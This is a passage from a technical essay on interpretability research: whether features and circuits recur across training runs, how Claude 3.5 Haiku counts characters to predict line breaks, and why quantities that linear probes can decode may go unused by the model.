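McCann's account doesn't explain why the similarity is so high. The fitted rotations in Pythia-70M look completely random, so a feature and its rotated counterpart should be almost perpendicular. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best accidental match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.16, but McCann reports an average of 0.91 to 0.93 for the middle layers. Perhaps the SAEs all started from the same random weights and training barely moved their output directions. Training them from different starting weights would test this. *A Testable Theory of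 Atomic Features* (2026) retrained SAEs for Gemini, a Google model, with a new random seed and matched 87% of features at a size of 4,096 but only 54.5% at 32,768. A match rate can therefore depend heavily on the SAEs themselves.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the models share features either. In the tiny model, the SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so a rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variance might score nearly as well as one that matched the features. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, so a rotation accounts for only part of how the features behave.

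### Shared words

A subspace that recurs across training runs may only reflect word statistics in the shared training text. The same is true of the susceptibility clusters that persist across the Pythia models.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia runs at many points in training. Between steps 16 and 256, the predictions quickly became more alike as they approached plain word frequencies. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as the models started to use context. Runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest never did. At the end of training, the runs still agreed more on function words than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. These results concern predictions rather than subspaces, but they suggest that a search for what the runs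 share will favour common words.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies and training data. They measured similarity with CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same set of sentences and ignores rotations. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the team shuffled the pairs. The team also used a single rotation to insert an English model's activation into a German model. In most cases, this moved the German model's answer to a question about a capital city towards the English model's answer.

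Shared word meanings might explain this result, though shared tokens can't. Words for the same thing appear in similar contexts across languages, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that used an approximate rotation to match the word vectors of two languages. For models that share a vocabulary, first subtracting each token's average activation would limit the comparison to the part of the activations that depends on context.

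### Different algorithms for the same task

A search for what recurs also assumes that the runs learned the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition use one of two algorithms, depending on their width and the strength of their attention. Both turn a number $a$ into an angle $\theta_a$, but they combine the angles differently:

$$\text{Clock: } (\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\; \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\; \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$$

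On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors, giving a sum at 210°, half of 420°. This sum gets shorter as the inputs move apart and is zero when they are opposite, as with 0 and 6.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They examined one trained network of each kind from the original study. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same disc, the shape the pizza formula predicts. In networks that receive the two numbers side by side, these inputs formed a torus (a doughnut shape) instead. The team treats the disc as a projection of the torus, so it counts both as the same family.

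*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes clock and pizza networks more abstractly. In one network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons responds most strongly to numbers about 4 apart. Other groups use other spacings, and together the groups single out the answer. So whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

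Independently trained language models can differ a lot in which attention heads they use for the same task. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M on sentences like the one about Mary and John. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, copied from another prompt, switch the answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the last run had five. The set also changed during training. In one run, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed above 94%.

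Different heads can carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in structure, but their connections mostly worked for other token frequencies, and their internal activations were interchangeable. The paper compared circuits across token frequencies rather than across training runs.

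Applying Schiffman's method to the ten Pythia-160M runs would test this across training runs. If a matrix from a run that needs one head also predicted how the run that needs five responds to a swapped name, the two runs would probably share an algorithm despite their different heads. If that matrix failed while matrices from similar runs succeeded, the two runs may have learned different algorithms, and a search for what all ten runs share would miss both algorithms.

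## Quantities that can be decoded and quantities that are used

A quantity can be easy to decode with a simple probe in every training run and still have no effect on the model's output. The two studies compared here both concern quantities that a model can get only by combining several tokens. A language model uses the decoded quantity in one study, but the small transformers in the other seem not to.

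### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, and language models learn to predict where each line ends. One of Michaud and colleagues' gradient clusters in Pythia-70M contained such predictions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line endings.

In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit, and Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79. If the text were about element 50, "tin" would fit. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the line's length.

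The counting starts in the first layer, where several attention heads attend to the last newline. One of them attends to it for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the tokens just before the current one. Its attention to the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head's output converts this to characters, at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads do the same over different distances. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

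To see how the model stores the count, the team averaged the activations after these layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisted curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variance. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for large counts were extremely long. A curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths, and a matrix can rotate it.

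At each newline, the model stores the length of the line that has just ended. "Boundary heads" then compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line. In the residual stream, the directions for the two quantities have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but Gurnee and colleagues found that one head's query and key matrices rotate them so that the similarity is almost 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. This head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

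Late in Haiku, the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted whether a newline should come next with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts a different word from the one in the text.

### Changing the count and misleading it

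Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that hold the character count from one early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they worked in three early layers, at the last two tokens, and replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six main directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

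The replacement experiment covers a single prompt, and a line with more characters usually has more tokens, so the averages may also encode the number of tokens. But the team could predict which inputs would make the count wrong. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point. When the team inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction.

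The team tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. With most of them, a newline became moderately less likely but was still the top prediction. A few, mostly symbols from code, had a much larger effect, and many of these also drew attention away from the newline. So the count mostly passes the substitution test, but it fails for some strings that have a special function elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. In hindsight, they write, some probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position in the line and line width. They also hadn't expected the model to store the width only at newlines. A set of sparse features, similar to those of an SAE, pointed them to the right quantities. Even a successful probe can fail to reveal the structure of a representation.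 A linear probe for the character count had an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the model stores the count on a curve.

Open models show a similar curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that Pythia-410M predicted 64% of newlines correctly, compared with at most 20% for the GPT-2 models, including one over three times its size. Probes for the count were also more accurate in Pythia-410M than in GPT-2 ($R^2$ of 0.72 versus 0.36), but this correlation doesn't show that the models use the count.

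In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing three directions that hold the curve made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had no effect. They then trained the model to bring the curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. But when they patched the cleaner helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The model uses the curve, but most of the improvement must come from other changes that training made.

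### Extracting one digit of a number

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to give one digit of a number in a chosen base. The input is a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, counted from the right and starting at 0. The right answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, 712 in base 5 is 10322, because $712 = 1\times625 + 0\times125 + 3\times25 + 2\times5 + 2$. The digit at position 2 is 3. The formula gets there by calculating $5^2 = 25$, dividing 712 by 25 to get 28.48, rounding down to 28, and taking the remainder after division by 5, which is 3.

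Darade and Thorat trained three models from different random seeds. On combinations of number and base that the models hadn't seen in training, they were right 99.83% of the time on average. Linear probes could decode every step of the formula:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the probe worked best | $R^2$ | $R^2$ using only the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 25 | At the digit $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
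| $N/B^D$ | 28.48 | At the digit $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | 28 | At the digit $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 3 | At an output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column shows how well a linear model predicts each quantity from $N$, $B$ and $D$ themselves. Predictions from the activations are much more accurate, and the steps appear roughly in the order of the formula. This suggests, but does not establish, that the models follow the formula.

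One reason for doubt is that probes also decoded the intermediate steps fairly well from the same networks before training, sometimes nearly as well as after training. For the two quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score.

### What the output reads

To find out what the output positions read from the digit $D$, the team first blocked attention from those positions to $D$. Accuracy fell to 32%, so this route matters. Blocking it only from layer 2 onwards left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it from layer 1 onwards lowered accuracy to 35%. The output therefore depends most on what these positions read early, before the quotients are easiest to decode.

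This ablation can't tell us which information matters, because the activation at $D$ contains the value of $D$ as well as the quotients. Darade and Thorat therefore let the output positions read this activation from another prompt, the donor, and left the rest of the model's processing as it was. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one input. If the output read the quotient, the answer should change whichever input differed. These are the results, with donors I made up for the example of 712 in base 5:

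| Input that differs | Example donor | Its quotient, rounded down | Its answer | Outputs that matched the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 812 instead of 712 | 32 | 2 | 0% |
| $B$ | 7 instead of 5 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| $D$ | 4 instead of 2 | 1 | 1 | 99.84% |

When only $N$ or $B$ differed, the models still gave the original answer every time. The route seems to carry information to the output about which digit to find, and the quotient stored alongside it does not affect the output.

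Darade and Thorat then searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. They worked backwards from the output positions and kept the connections whose removal lowered accuracy. The resulting circuits used about 20% of the available connections and were right 93.4% of the time. In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. Of the 18 connections found in any of the three models, 17 occurred in all three. Repeating the search with stricter and looser thresholds revealed no consistent connection that combined the three inputs before the output.

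The models may still follow the formula. Darade and Thorat didn't work out what happens at the output positions, where all three inputs arrive, so the models could calculate the quotient again there. The search also doesn't rule out other circuits that work. The experiments do show that the information the output uses from $D$ isn't the quotient that probes find there.

### Why decodable information can go unused

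According to the probe, the quotient at $D$ largely passes both the substitution test and the context test. The inputs 712, 5 and 2 have a rounded quotient of 28, and so do 285, 10 and 1, so the probe should give nearly the same value for both sets. If we keep the digit 2 at position $D$ but change $N$ from 712 to 812, the probe's value should rise from 28 to 32.

Whether the quotient also affects the output depends on what the weights of later components read from the activation. In Haiku, the boundary heads' weights align the count with the line width, so the heads respond to the count. In the digit models, the heads at the output read the value of $D$ but not the quotient. A probe has its own weights, so it can read information that no part of the model reads.

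Changing one quantity at a time distinguished the two cases. Replacing Haiku's count changed where it broke the line, while replacing the quotient in the digit models had no effect unless $D$ differed too. Ablation alone would have been misleading, since blocking the route from $D$ seriously damaged performance even though the models showed no visible sign of using the quotient.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it might compute a quantity it doesn't use. Darade and Thorat suggest that the operations the output positions need may also run at $D$ and produce related quantities there as a side effect.

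### When the probe points in the wrong direction

If an intervention along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the quantity. The probe may simply have found the wrong direction, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show. For each of the independent directions in which the activations vary, a linear regression probe has the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

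Here cov is the direction's covariance with the quantity, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe puts far more weight on the direction that hardly varies. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights are about 0.50 and 0.10.

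Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction that a probe finds for people's years of birth. They replaced one person's value along that direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. The probe fitted without a penalty decoded birth years best on the data used to fit it, but replacing values along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. With a well-chosen penalty, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to change the output.

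*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that probes could decode many task variables from a model that solves Sudokus and mazes, but that removing the probes' directions often had about as little effect as removing random ones. Given Emneby and colleagues' results, this doesn't prove that the model ignores those variables. Darade and Thorat's probes had no penalty either, but their main test avoids the problem because it replaced everything the output could read from $D$, not just one direction.

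A single probe can also combine used and unused information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) splits a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. Only about 12% of the probe's highest-weighted features were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted highly. Some difference was likely because the team chose the shared features partly by the gradient of the answer.

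A model can also use a quantity that probes can hardly decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations of the objects changed the predicted count, although probes could hardly decode the count there. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well, but patching the same positions no longer changed the prediction.

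### Redundant routes

The quotient might still be used even if changing one route has no effect, because a second route might also carry it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this problem to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so taking one away changes nothing and makes it seem that neither was a cause. Backup heads that take over after an ablation are a related case. Mueller recommends removing several components together and adding a component's signal where it would normally be absent.

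Patching can reveal a route that ablation misses. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a score, and the model answers "no" whenever the total is negative. If we remove one, the total is still −0.5 and the answer stays the same. If we replace it with a value of +1 from another prompt, the total becomes +0.5 and the answer changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist, but also that the effect of ablation doesn't generally limit the effect of patching, or vice versa. A patch could therefore also fail to change the answer if the other component's contribution were negative enough.

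In the digit models, the order of the input rules out a second route from elsewhere in the prompt. $N$ comes first, then $B$, then $D$, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the positions for $N$ and $B$ contain no information about $D$. The position for $D$ is therefore the only one before the output where the model could have calculated the quotient, and the patches covered the connections from there to both output positions in every layer.

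The output positions could still calculate the quotient themselves and use their own result when it conflicts with the one from $D$. The copy at $D$ would then be a backup, but it can't be a complete one. The circuit search kept direct connections from $N$ because removing them lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, and a complete backup would have prevented that drop.

The quotient might still serve as a partial backup. To test this, Darade and Thorat could block the direct connections from $N$ and then patch in a donor with a different $N$. If the models gave the donor's answer more often than without the patch, that would show that the output can use the quotient. They could also measure changes in the probability of the donor's answer, since a weak contribution might not change the digit the model writes.
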